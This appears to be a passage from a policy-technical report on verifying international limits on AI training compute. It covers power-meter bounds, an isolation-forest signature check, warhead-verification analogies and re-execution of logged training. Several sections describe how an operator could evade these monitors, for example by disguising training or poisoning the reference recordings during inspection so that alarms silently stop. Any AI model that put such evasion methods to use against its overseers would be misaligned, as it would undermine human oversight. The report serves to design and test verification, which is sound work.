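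Finally, the calculation uses only total energy. Chips cannot change their power arbitrarily from one moment to the next, so a verifier who recorded power over time and understood these constraints could probably rule out some explanations that fit the total energy.

### Why it may be too low

The most important omission is voltage. The researchers could not set the clock on their computing platform, and it stayed between 1.335 and 1.41 gigahertz during the tests of declared work. An A100's clock can run from 0.21 to 1.41 gigahertz, according to *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026). On the cards tested in that paper, power rose roughly in a straight line with clock speed up to a certain point and more steeply beyond it. The A100 figures for β therefore come from a small part of the range, near the top, where each operation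 tends to use more energy.

If a lower voltage cut the energy of the lowest-energy declared and hidden operations by a third, as a factor of 1.5 implies, r_min would be 0.73 pJ and r_hid 0.34 pJ. By a rough calculation, β* would then rise to about 1.5 with everything else unchanged. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a slower clock also leaves less capacity for hidden work.

The power readings are another weakness, because they came from an energy counter on the chip. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, 2023) found that the standard power readings on A100s and H100s cover only a quarter of the running time, so they can miss large changes during the rest. It is unclear whether the energy counter has the same gap. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, and the 5 per cent allowance comes from its documentation for much older cards.

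The gap should matter less for the declared work, because Kimpson and colleagues repeated a single multiplication throughout each of those measurements. Their tests of hidden work mixed busy and idle periods, so a gap could distort those figures more. Enskat and Wiesner also compared on-chip readings with an external meter on two other types of card, and the readings agreed closely apart from a constant difference due to the rest of the server. An inspector's meter would still have its own errors and would include losses in the power supply and possibly cooling. Each extra 10 watts of uncertainty per card adds about 0.03 to β*.

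The range for declared work, 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, may also be too narrow for facilities that serve models. It comes from large matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Serving also involves decode, which moves far more data to and from memory per operation, so its energy per operation is higher and harder to predict. A verifier who applied the range to decode would raise false alarms against honest operators. A wider range would avoid them but leave room for more hidden computation.

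All the energy figures come from Kimpson and colleagues' measurements of one model of card, the A100. The main figures agreed to within 2 or 3 per cent on three more A100s. Newer chips also offer faster number formats. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's B200 performed 7,700 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and 1,926 trillion on 16-bit ones, so γ could be 4. If the B200's energy figures were the same as the A100's, β* would then be about 1.56. However fast the hidden format, β* could not exceed s + b, which is about 2.4 for an A100. The corresponding limit for a B200 is unknown.

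## Training methods and rules that a power trace cannot tell apart

Even if a verifier could count every operation from a power reading, it would not know which model the operations were for, what data they processed or why the operator ran them. Many proposed rules depend on these facts.

### Facts without a dependable trace

A chip draws almost the same current whether a training run keeps or discards its weight updates. Kimpson's November 2026 tests on an H200 included training runs that discarded every update, which left the model unchanged. A signature check, which tests whether a chip's current looks like recordings of its declared work, flagged every five-second window of these runs, just as it flagged real training.

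Identifying the model is nearly as hard. The power traces that Wang and colleagues recorded changed with a model's size and architecture, but also with the fine-tuning method and the way the work was divided among cards. When each card held different layers of a model, overlapping activity on neighbouring cards produced surges in total power, whereas when every card ran a full copy, the cards' power rose and fell together at a higher level. A new pattern could therefore mean a new model or a new arrangement of the old one. Two versions of a model that differ only in their weights, such as one with safety training and one without, perform the same operations and should produce almost identical traces.

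The subject of the training data is even harder to identify from a power trace. The values a chip multiplies affect how much power it draws, but a batch of chemistry papers and a batch of novels both reach the chip as varied numbers in matrices of the same size.

A power trace also doesn't show which weights a training run started from. A verifier needs to know this to apply California's threshold, which counts later training on an existing model. Three runs of 4 × 10^25 operations might produce three separate models, each below the 10^26 threshold, or they might be three stages of training one model that exceeds it. The power traces could be the same in both cases.

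For a similar reason, a developer's total energy use is a poor guide to how much computing went into training any one model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of openly available language models. Its developers used 8.34 million chip-hours, excluding synthetic data generation, and only 18 per cent went into the final training runs. The rest went into experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. A verifier who attributed all 8.34 million chip-hours to training the released models would overstate the computing used for that training more than fivefold.

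### Training that mostly generates text

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now use this method to teach models to reason through problems at length.

In reinforcement learning, generating answers usually takes most of the training time, especially when the answers are long. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), generation took 49 per cent of the average training step for a model with 32 billion parameters, and 58 per cent when the answers contained longer reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports 58 to 71 per cent for a smaller model. When answers can run to 16,000 tokens, generation can use 70 per cent of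 the computing resources, according to *SortedRL* (2026). With a limit of 32,000 tokens, *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 95 per cent of the time. Energy figures are rarer, but Morrison and colleagues estimate that generation used 87 per cent of the energy in the training stages specific to Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

These runs cycle much more slowly than the cadence tracker expects, which looks for cycles of a few seconds or less. A single round of generation for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL*. In the tests in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), the answers from one round formed a single training batch, so the weights changed only once per round. With one update every 15 to 20 minutes, a run would complete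 fewer than 100 cycles a day, compared with about 86,000 at one update a second.

The rounds are also uneven, because a synchronous run has to wait for the longest answer. In one test in *EfficientRollout*, half the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99 per cent within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* describes a step in which the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76 per cent of the generation time. A facility's power would probably fall towards the end of each round and rise again when the next stage began, at intervals that depended on the length of the longest answer.

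How much of this reaches a facility's meter depends on how the developer arranges the chips. Sharma and colleagues describe three common arrangements:

- The same chips alternate between generating and training, so the whole load changes at once.
- Two groups of chips take turns, and each waits while the other works. Their swings should partly cancel at a shared meter.
- Both groups work at the same time, with the training group using answers generated earlier. This arrangement has the least regular alternation.

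Olmo 3's developers used the third. The generating chips drew about 600 watts each, while the training chips averaged between 130 and 220 watts because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for answers. Morrison and colleagues call the generating work "functionally identical" to serving a model on a large scale. A classifier that labelled a generating chip "inference" would be correct, even though the project as a whole is training a model. The generating chips send their text to the training chips and receive updated weights back, but a power meter doesn't measure where data goes.

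An agreement therefore has to state whether generating text counts as training. If it counts only the work of adjusting weights, it will miss most of the computing in reinforcement learning. In the stages specific to Olmo 3's large reasoning model, at most 13 per cent of the energy would count. If the agreement includes generation, the verifier has to separate text written for training from text written for customers, and a power meter can't do that. Counting every operation on the chips avoids the need to separate them, but the agreement would then also limit commercial services.

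For some models, the later stages of training still use a small part of the energy. Training the base model shared by Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter versions took 1,515 megawatt-hours, while the later stages of the reasoning version took 98. Most of that base training was conventional pretraining, the kind of work the cadence tracker was designed for. Developers rarely publish such figures, so the split between base training and later stages at the leading companies is unclear.

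### One run across several sites

Some training clusters already span a region of data centres, as *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes. To cope with slower connections over longer distances, developers can let each site take many training steps alone and combine the results occasionally.

When several sites train one model, the chips at each site still have to synchronize with one another, so a meter there should show the usual repeating pattern, perhaps with a longer pause when the sites exchange results. This is a prediction, since *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates only one facility with one meter. Showing that the sites are training the same model would be harder. Pauses that coincide would be a clue, but a power trace does not record what the sites exchanged.

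War on the Rocks treats a distributed run as a problem of accounting and attribution, and a secret cluster as a problem of detection. The difference matters when governments draft a threshold. Executive Order 14110 counted machines towards a large cluster only if they were in one data centre. If ten sites each contribute 2 × 10^25 operations to one model, the run exceeds the 10^26 threshold even though each site reaches only a fifth of that threshold. A threshold for the whole run would cover this case, but the operator would have to declare which sites take part. If the sites are in different countries, their governments would also have to share the readings.

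### What a meter adds to the rules of 2026

Of the rules under discussion, advance declaration of large runs is probably the best suited to power monitoring. Under the agreement that War on the Rocks describes, a verifier needs to discover an undeclared run early enough to respond. A large pretraining run lasts for weeks or months, and in simulation the cadence tracker flagged most disguised runs within a day. The meter can therefore give inspectors an early reason to visit, but its readings can't establish that the run is above the threshold, because a permitted smaller run can have the same rhythm.

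To check compliance with a cap on training computation, a verifier needs to know how much computation a run used, but a power meter gives only the loose upper limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated. Even an exact count would become less informative over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. A run that complies with the cap could eventually produce the kind of model that the cap was meant to prevent.

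Other proposals concern the speed of AI development. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, the 1,224 signatories wanted the means to slow down in future, not an immediate slowdown.

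The letter sets no limit on automated research, so there is nothing yet for a meter to check. Such a limit would be hard to monitor through power anyway. AI models doing research write code and plan experiments, which is inference, and start many small training runs. On a meter, the inference looks like serving customers and the small runs look like permitted training. Power readings would be more useful if companies had to keep automated research on separate clusters, where a verifier could at least limit the total energy.

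In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants legislation that covers risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and the overall pace of development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he suggests a speed limit with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt.

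To enforce that wait, a verifier would have to know which model was running and whether its work was for safety, and neither can be determined from power use. The evaluators inside the company could find out. Amodei argued in an essay that September that they could check whether a company follows the practices it claims, as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

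To control the general pace of AI development, Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap computation. A power meter can't measure capability, but it can help check that a blocked run has not started. Diario TI reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A meter on a cluster reserved for that run could provide evidence that no large synchronous run was under way there, though the company might have started it elsewhere.

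OpenAI's proposal also concerns capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve. The company wants to base them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed common limits based on this measure a week earlier, but did not specify the first limit or when it should apply, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports.

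An inspector can measure perplexity only by running the model on a test text. The energy used in training cannot replace this test, because better data or a better algorithm can lower perplexity without using more energy. OpenAI also wants companies to pass the first limit only if people can still monitor their models adequately, and checking this also requires testing the model.

A meter would become useful once a company reached a limit and had to stop training. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that it often doesn't know whether other companies apply comparable standards. If a company stopped all training at a site, a meter could help show this to its rivals. But if it paused only its most capable models and kept training smaller ones, the meter would show that training continued, not which models were being trained.

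### Writing the rule around the meter

Governments could also choose rules that suit power monitoring. Kimpson suggests requiring operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload counts as an anomaly. An undeclared training run would then be a breach even if it discarded its updates. As under nuclear safeguards, an anomaly would lead to an investigation rather than a finding of guilt, since the operator might have an innocent explanation.

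A stricter agreement could permit only listed workloads on listed chips. If a site's list allowed only serving, any training there would be a violation, and the verifier would not need to estimate its size or discover its purpose. The ambiguity of power traces would then matter much less. But operators often change their models and software, and each new kind of workload would have to be added to the list before it could run. A list that permits serving would also, in practice, permit the text-generation stage of reinforcement learning, unless the agreement separately restricted where the generated text could go.

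The 1963 test ban is a precedent for limiting a rule to what the parties can verify. The parties were able to sign it because it left out underground tests, but they continued those tests.

A limit on electricity itself would suit a power meter best, because a verifier could check compliance without converting energy into operations. But the amount of computing such a limit allows would increase as operators became more efficient. In one test on 40 H100s, Sharma and colleagues reduced the energy used per training token by 28 per cent just by lowering clock speeds, and lost less than 1 per cent of throughput. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit as operators made such savings and bought more efficient chips. At every level, the limit would restrict services to customers as much as training.

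## Checking a chip against the work its operator declared

If operators have to declare every workload, a verifier only needs to check whether a chip's current looks like the declared work. Scher and Thiergart proposed this test, the signature check, as an alternative to using a classifier to tell whether the current looks like training.

They saw two weaknesses in such a classifier. The verifier would fit it to its own chips, but the operator might use different models and software, and perhaps chips of its own design. The operator could also disguise training as inference by slowing it down. In their example, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed and inference uses 20 per cent. Slowing the training to 20 per cent would make the two look more alike, but it would require twice the time or twice as many chips, which a government might accept.

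To pass a signature check, hidden training has to resemble a particular permitted job, such as serving one named model on 128 H100s, not just look unlike training.

Inspectors need temporary access to the operator's code so they can confirm that the chips are running the declared work while they record its power draw. After that, they need only the meter. The recording doesn't have to involve sensitive data, since the subject of the text the chips process should barely affect the power draw. But the code is valuable, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see it might have to live on site for a time with limited contact with their home country.

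Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier instead record the signatures on similar chips in a secured cluster. This prevents the operator from interfering with the recording, but the signatures may not match the operator's chips exactly, and someone may have tampered with the verifier's chips before it received them. In this version, the verifier counts the chip-hours that match an expected signature and checks whether the remaining chip-hours could be enough for a violation.

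A count of chip-hours doesn't have to be exact. On 10,000 A100s running at half of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 1 per cent of a month's chip-hours is about 4 × 10^22 operations. At that rate, hidden work would take about 200 years to reach 10^26. The weakness is that an operator might be able to fit the declared work into fewer chip-hours without changing the work's signature, and use the remaining hours for something else.

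### A model fitted only to permitted work

In November 2026, Kimpson tested a signature check on an external signal, having found no earlier study of one. The experiment used 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200 running a small language model, the same recordings on which Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers had disagreed. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Other recordings contained undisguised training, calculations unrelated to AI, and training disguised in five ways: sharing the chip with inference, alternating with inference, irregular timing, padding and a power cap.

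The analysis divides the current into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, adapted from the 30 that Gargiulo and Kulp used. An isolation forest then scores how unusual each window is compared with windows of permitted work.

The forest consists of 500 decision trees. To build a tree, the software takes a random sample of permitted windows, picks one of the 25 numbers at random and splits the sample at a random value of that number. It keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way until the windows are alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth. A typical window has many close neighbours, so separating it from them takes many splits. An unusual window is alone after a few. The score is

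s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window, and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. With the software's default sample of 256 windows, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes only five scores 0.71.

The verifier also needs a threshold score above which a window counts as unlike the declared work. Kimpson took 340 windows from separate recordings of decode and idle, made on another day, and set the threshold at the score that 95 per cent of them fell below. That score was 0.629, which corresponds to just under seven splits. The recordings had to be separate because a forest tends to give lower scores to the windows used to build it than to new ones.

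The recordings used to fit the forest and those used to set the threshold together make up the reference. Neither set contains any training.

The monitor scores a new five-second window every second, so consecutive windows overlap. It raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

### Hidden training found, and false alarms

The forest flagged every window in which training shared the chip with inference and at least 99.9 per cent of windows for each of the other four disguises.

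Kimpson then ran the monitor continuously over a day of recordings kept for testing, which included 192 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. Four episodes were incomplete. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, probably left over from the previous episode. These 47 still counted as detected because the monitor flagged at most a fifth of the windows between episodes.

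The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the 0.475 hours of active inference, all of it decode, but that is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day for each busy card. The false-alarm rate for prefill is even less certain, because the test day included no prefill.

Even the false-alarm rate for idle cards would be too high for a large facility. At one every 8.35 hours per card, 10,000 idle cards would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour. A stricter alarm rule might help, since the monitor still detected all 188 episodes when an alarm required five flagged windows in a row. The verifier could also wait until many cards raised alarms together, but nobody has tested this.

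The margin between permitted and hidden work was also small. In the hardest run, where training shared the chip with inference, the lowest-scoring window scored 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. That threshold came from only two short recordings, and resampling them gave values from 0.545 to 0.641. None of the disguises was designed to defeat this monitor. The tests also left out diluted LoRA, the disguise that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to detect.

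Much of the success may come from recording the permitted work on the same card that the verifier later monitors. Kimpson also fitted a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's type to recordings from that card, including examples of training. It too detected all 188 episodes, but it was weaker against irregular timing, with a detection rate of 76 per cent in one run, and it raised three false alarms during the decode. The signature check did slightly better without any examples of training, which is useful to a verifier who can't predict how an operator would disguise training.

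### When the reference is wrong

The forest has no information beyond its reference data, so a mistake in that data can disable the whole check. This can happen without any cheating, for example if inspectors forget to record one of the declared workloads.

The table shows what happened when Kimpson left workloads out.

| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training episodes | Alarms on declared work |
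|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 detected | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | An alarm was already on when 164 of 188 began | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 missed | None |

When the reference included only decode, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle. This made the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice the problem immediately.

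Adding idle only to the threshold recordings caused a much worse failure. Because the forest was fitted only to decode, it gave idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scored below the new threshold, and the monitor missed all of it. Prefill, which had previously raised alarms because it was missing from the reference, was no longer flagged either, so the monitor would have appeared to the verifier to be working perfectly.

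An operator could cause the same silent failure on purpose by training while inspectors record the reference. A minute and a half of training (18 windows, or about 5 per cent of the threshold recordings) was enough to stop the monitor from flagging any of the hardest shared-chip run. This is because the threshold is the score that 95 per cent of the windows fall below, so once training windows fill the top 5 per cent, the threshold lies among their scores.

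Contaminating the recordings used to fit the forest affected detection less uniformly. When training made up 7 per cent of the windows in those recordings, the monitor no longer flagged ordinary fine-tuning but still flagged all the LoRA fine-tuning. Detection of the hardest shared-chip run fell to zero only when training made up about 60 per cent of the windows. Kimpson used ordinary training runs for these tests, so an operator who chose the contamination carefully might need less.

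A lack of alarms therefore doesn't prove that the monitor works. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip and checking that it is flagged. A working monitor flagged 100 per cent of open training, while the faulty one, which had idle recordings only in the set used for its threshold, flagged 0.17 per cent. A single test would have exposed the fault.

However, open training is too easy a test for a contaminated threshold. The monitor that missed the hardest shared-chip run still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of open training. The test runs have to resemble the permitted work as closely as hidden training might, so the verifier needs examples of disguised training after all, to test the monitor but not to fit it.

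The verifier also has to record the reference on several days. In a separate check, a monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of one decode run flagged 29 per cent of decode from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run. Once the reference is complete, the verifier should test the monitor on new recordings of every declared workload, since a workload missing from the reference will usually raise alarms.

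Even with these precautions, inspectors would still need to witness the recordings and make sure that the chip isn't also training. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how much access to the code this would take. An outside classifier could screen the recordings for training, but the one Kimpson considered, Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened classifier, would reject honest prefill.

### The golden warhead

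Nuclear arms control poses a similar problem. When a country offers a warhead for dismantling, inspectors have to confirm that it is real without learning how it works. Yan and Glaser describe two approaches in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. In the attribute approach, inspectors check for agreed properties, such as more than two kilograms of plutonium. In the template approach, they compare the warhead's radiation with that of a reference warhead known or believed to be genuine.

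A classifier that looks for signs of training resembles the attribute approach, and a signature check resembles the template approach. According to Yan and Glaser, experts generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to large numbers of items of the same type. The most fundamental difficulty with templates is showing that the reference warhead, often called the golden warhead, is authentic. Researchers haven't found a way to avoid needing an authenticated reference. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a new way to compare warheads without revealing their design, but the method still needs a "golden copy" that inspectors have already authenticated.

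The usual answer is surprise. *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* (1991) proposed that inspectors visit a site, pick a small sample of warheads at random and record their signature. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that inspectors could expect a warhead taken from a deployed missile to be real because the country's nuclear deterrent depends on real warheads.

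Something similar might work for a commercial AI service. If inspectors chose a chip at random during a busy hour, it would probably be doing genuine inference, because the company would lose customers if too many of its chips were running fake workloads. But the recording could still include training, since a chip can serve customers and train a model at the same time, and even a small amount of training is enough to make the threshold unreliable. A surprise visit would therefore help establish that the declared work was real, but inspectors would still have to check what else was running.

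Warheads of one type also stay nearly the same for years, so inspectors can use one authenticated template for many inspections. But an AI company may change its models or software every few weeks, and each change could require a new template.

### After an alarm

An alarm from a signature check shows that the chip did something unlike the declared work, but not that it was training. In Kimpson's test, calculations unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. The score can't be used to tell these kinds of work apart either, because hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The scores are probably so close because the monitor's trees split only within the range of the permitted work, so everything outside that range ends up in the same few outer branches.

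Nuclear inspectors also have to act on inconclusive evidence. The IAEA (2022), the agency that inspects civil nuclear sites, defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material or the misuse of safeguarded items. The term also covers problems that prevent the agency from reaching a conclusion, such as a refusal to let inspectors in or tampering with their equipment. A compute agreement could similarly count an operator's refusal to explain an alarm as an anomaly.

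If the operator can't convincingly attribute the alarm to something like a diagnostic test or an update missing from the declaration, Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors review the code to decide whether the operator broke the agreement or the reference needs updating. They don't specify how often inspectors could do this or how much they could see. Under the IAEA's rules for "managed access", a state can set conditions on a visit to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still do what they need to resolve the question. A code review could work similarly, with customers' data hidden unless inspectors need it to explain the alarm.

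The timing would have to be different. The IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice of such visits, or as little as two hours when its inspectors are already at the site. Nuclear material can leave traces that inspectors can sample later, but a chip can change jobs within seconds, so an inspector who arrived the next day might find only the declared work running.

The verifier would therefore need evidence from the time of the alarm. A sealed recording of the current could confirm that the chip departed from the work its operator declared. Inspectors would need logs or copies of the chip's memory that the operator couldn't alter to find out what it was doing instead. The agreement would have to require the operator to keep them.

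If the alarm turns out to come from a permitted workload, inspectors have to add a recording of that workload to the reference. They should witness this recording as carefully as the original ones, because it could also be contaminated.

### Many models and frequent updates

Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to run a fairly small number of inference workloads, since most customers want either the best model or the best value. If so, a modest set of signatures could cover most of the computing. What counts as a separate workload is less clear, because the same model might have one signature on 16 chips and another on 128.

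In Kimpson's experiment, a single forest accepted decode, prefill and idle, so a verifier may not need a separate detector for each workload. But all three came from one small model on one card, and the experiment didn't measure how the reference would grow with more models or changing numbers of users.

Suppose an operator serves ten models, each in four hardware configurations and at three levels of demand, for a total of 120 workloads. For decode, the reference included three recordings of about 14 minutes each. Doing the same for all 120 workloads would take about 85 hours of witnessed recording for each type of chip. This is manageable once, but much less so if it has to be repeated for weekly software updates. The total would be higher if cards of the same type differ enough to need their own recordings.

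A larger reference also makes training easier to hide, because the training has to resemble only one of the permitted workloads. The problem is most serious where the operator is allowed to do some training, because an accurate reference would then have to include fine-tuning. In the contamination tests, a small amount of fine-tuning in the reference was enough to hide additional fine-tuning. The signature check is therefore currently best suited to sites that only serve models.

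Computer-security researchers have tried to make reference recordings easier to reuse. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that a single recording of a whole program works poorly on GPUs, because the timing shifts with the input, the scheduling and whatever else is running. They divide each program into short segments and check each one against its own reference. On two NVIDIA cards, under controlled conditions, this method detected up to 100 per cent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate as low as zero.

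A verifier might similarly build references for operations that many models share, so that a new model would need fewer recordings. However, *ShadowScope* uses the chip's own performance counters, and the monitored program has to send markers showing where each segment starts and ends. This is reasonable when a program's owner wants protection from intruders, but a verifier could not trust the markers because the operator controls the program that sends them.

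An agreement could also limit how often operators change the workloads at monitored sites. Inspectors would then need fewer recordings, but operators would have to wait longer to install improvements and security fixes.

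## Re-running declared work and watching the network

A signature check can show that a chip's current resembles that of permitted work, but not that the work produced the results the operator declared. Kimpson and colleagues' power bound has a similar gap because it assumes that the declared work ran. A verifier can address both problems with re-execution, running a sample of the declared work again on hardware it trusts.

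### From log to comparison

The operator has to fix its records before it knows which ones the verifier will examine. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning training, sets out the steps:

1. The operator divides the training run into segments and saves the state of the training at each boundary, including the weights and the optimiser's settings.
2. The operator calculates a hash of these records and sends it to the verifier. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the data changes, so the operator can't alter a record later without the verifier noticing.
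3. The verifier draws some of the segments at random.
4. For each one, the operator supplies the starting state, the batches of data and the weights it claims to have reached. The verifier checks these against the hash.
5. The verifier runs the segment again from the starting state and compares the weights.

The comparison in *SciCheck* uses a relative error:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ ÷ ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the starting weights, w′ is the end weights the operator claims, and ŵ is the end weights from the re-run. The double bars stand for the overall size of a difference. The error e is 0 if the claimed weights match the re-run perfectly, and 1 if the operator did no training and handed back the starting weights. The verifier accepts the run if the largest error in the sample is below a tolerance, which it sets by re-running honest segments of its own and adding a margin.

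If a fraction p of the segments is false, k random draws will include at least one false segment with a probability of about 1 − (1 − p)^k. If an operator falsified 10 per cent of a run, thirty draws would catch it 96 times in 100, however long the run was.

How much the verifier has to re-run depends on how often the operator saves the state. Suppose a run of 80,000 steps has a saved state every 100 steps, which makes 800 segments. If 10 per cent of the run is falsified, the verifier has to re-run 28 segments, or 3.5 per cent of the run, for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If only 1 per cent is falsified, it has to re-run about 250 segments, nearly a third of the run. Saving the state after every step would cut that to about 300 steps, or 0.4 per cent, but would take 100 times as much storage. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme, also lets the parties choose the length of a segment.

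For inference, the verifier re-runs a random sample of prompts instead.

A match shows that the declared work leads to the declared results, but it doesn't prove that the operator did the work, because there may be a way to produce a convincing record with less computing. Baker and colleagues list constraints that would make forgery harder, such as random starting weights, a random order for the training data, and a limit on the computing available for the forgery. A power meter could help enforce the limit on computing. Researchers have done only limited testing of such defences, and nobody has shown that they would stop a new kind of forgery. A random data order is impossible in reinforcement learning when the model writes its own training data as it goes.

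An operator might also declare duplicate or unnecessary work that it never ran, to free chips for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the declarations for near-duplicates and unused calculations, but expect the unused calculations to be the hardest to find.

### Honest results that don't match

Chips round almost every sum of fractions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order varies with the type of chip, the software and the batch size. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an auditor who repeats a correct computation may therefore not get exactly the same bits. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues report in *DiFR* (2025) that in one test, a large language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

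Their solution for inference is to measure the differences and tolerate small ones. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software typically adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise, and more than 98 per cent of the tokens match. For each token, the verifier calculates

δ = z(v) − z(c)

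where z is a token's score in the re-run, including the noise, v is the token with the highest score, and c is the token the operator reported. If the two tokens match, δ is 0. If rounding tipped a near-tie, δ is small. A different model or setting tends to make it larger.

Averaged over 300 tokens, this measure distinguished an honest model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly. Small deviations were harder to detect when the verifier had to accept results from both A100s and H200s, because the honest results then varied more. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier can feed in the whole answer at once, as in prefill. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode.

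Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, eliminated the differences instead. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s, using software that fixes the order of every addition and every batch of data. Anyone can re-run a training step on another type of chip, including an ordinary processor, and get exactly the same bits. But ordinary optimised software was about five times as fast on the same 48 chips, so a run that takes three months with ordinary software would take more than a year with theirs.

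Exact matching helps if the verifier is worried about a few altered training examples, which can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. It is probably unnecessary for an agreement on the amount of computing, where the verifier is looking for much larger falsifications. Baker and colleagues also expect operators to be able to control randomness in inference with little overhead, though matching results across different types of chip may remain difficult.

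### A cluster both sides can trust

To re-run a segment, the verifier needs the model's weights and data, which the operator may regard as its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides help control. The verifier supplies the chips, secures them and runs the tests. The operator controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and unapproved cables, and searches people as they leave. The verifier can then take out only an agreed amount of information. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order", and no pair of rival states has built any.

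The cluster can at least be small and slow. If an operator uses 10,000 chips to generate answers and the verifier checks one answer in 1,000, ten similar chips would be enough, or perhaps three if the verifier uses the faster prefill. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests using simple code that reviewers can inspect closely, and having several independent teams run separate servers so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them. The verifier need not load a whole model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the operator records the values that pass between blocks of layers, and the client recomputes only selected blocks in a protected part of a processor.

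The operator also has to store its records, including customers' prompts, for as long as the verifier may ask for them. Baker and colleagues expect the storage to be cheap, but keeping the prompts creates a privacy risk.

### What re-execution does to the power bound

The hidden-compute bound for an A100 comes from the formula β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ). Here γ is the speed advantage of the hidden number format, and s and b reflect the verifier's uncertainty about the energy used by the declared work and by the idle chip. With only a meter and a check on the declared number format, s is 2.14, b is 0.26 and β* is 1.16.

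Re-execution reduces s. The verifier runs the declared work with its real data and measures the energy per operation, so it no longer has to allow for everything from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. What remains is the difference between its own card and the operator's, which Kimpson and colleagues assume is 0.05 pJ. The minimum cost of a hidden operation is still 0.51 pJ, and b doesn't change:

s = 0.05 / 0.51 ≈ 0.10

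b ≈ 0.26, as before

β* = 2 × (0.10 + 0.26) / (0.10 + 2) ≈ 0.34

Kimpson and colleagues then add two assumptions about the operator, which lower the bound to 0.059. The table applies each step to the earlier example of 10,000 A100s, again assuming that the bound for one card holds for all of them.

| Step, added to those above | Learned or assumed | β* | Time for hidden work to reach 10^26 operations |
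|---|---|---|---|
| Meter and a checked number format | Learned, if the format check works | 1.16 | 11 months |
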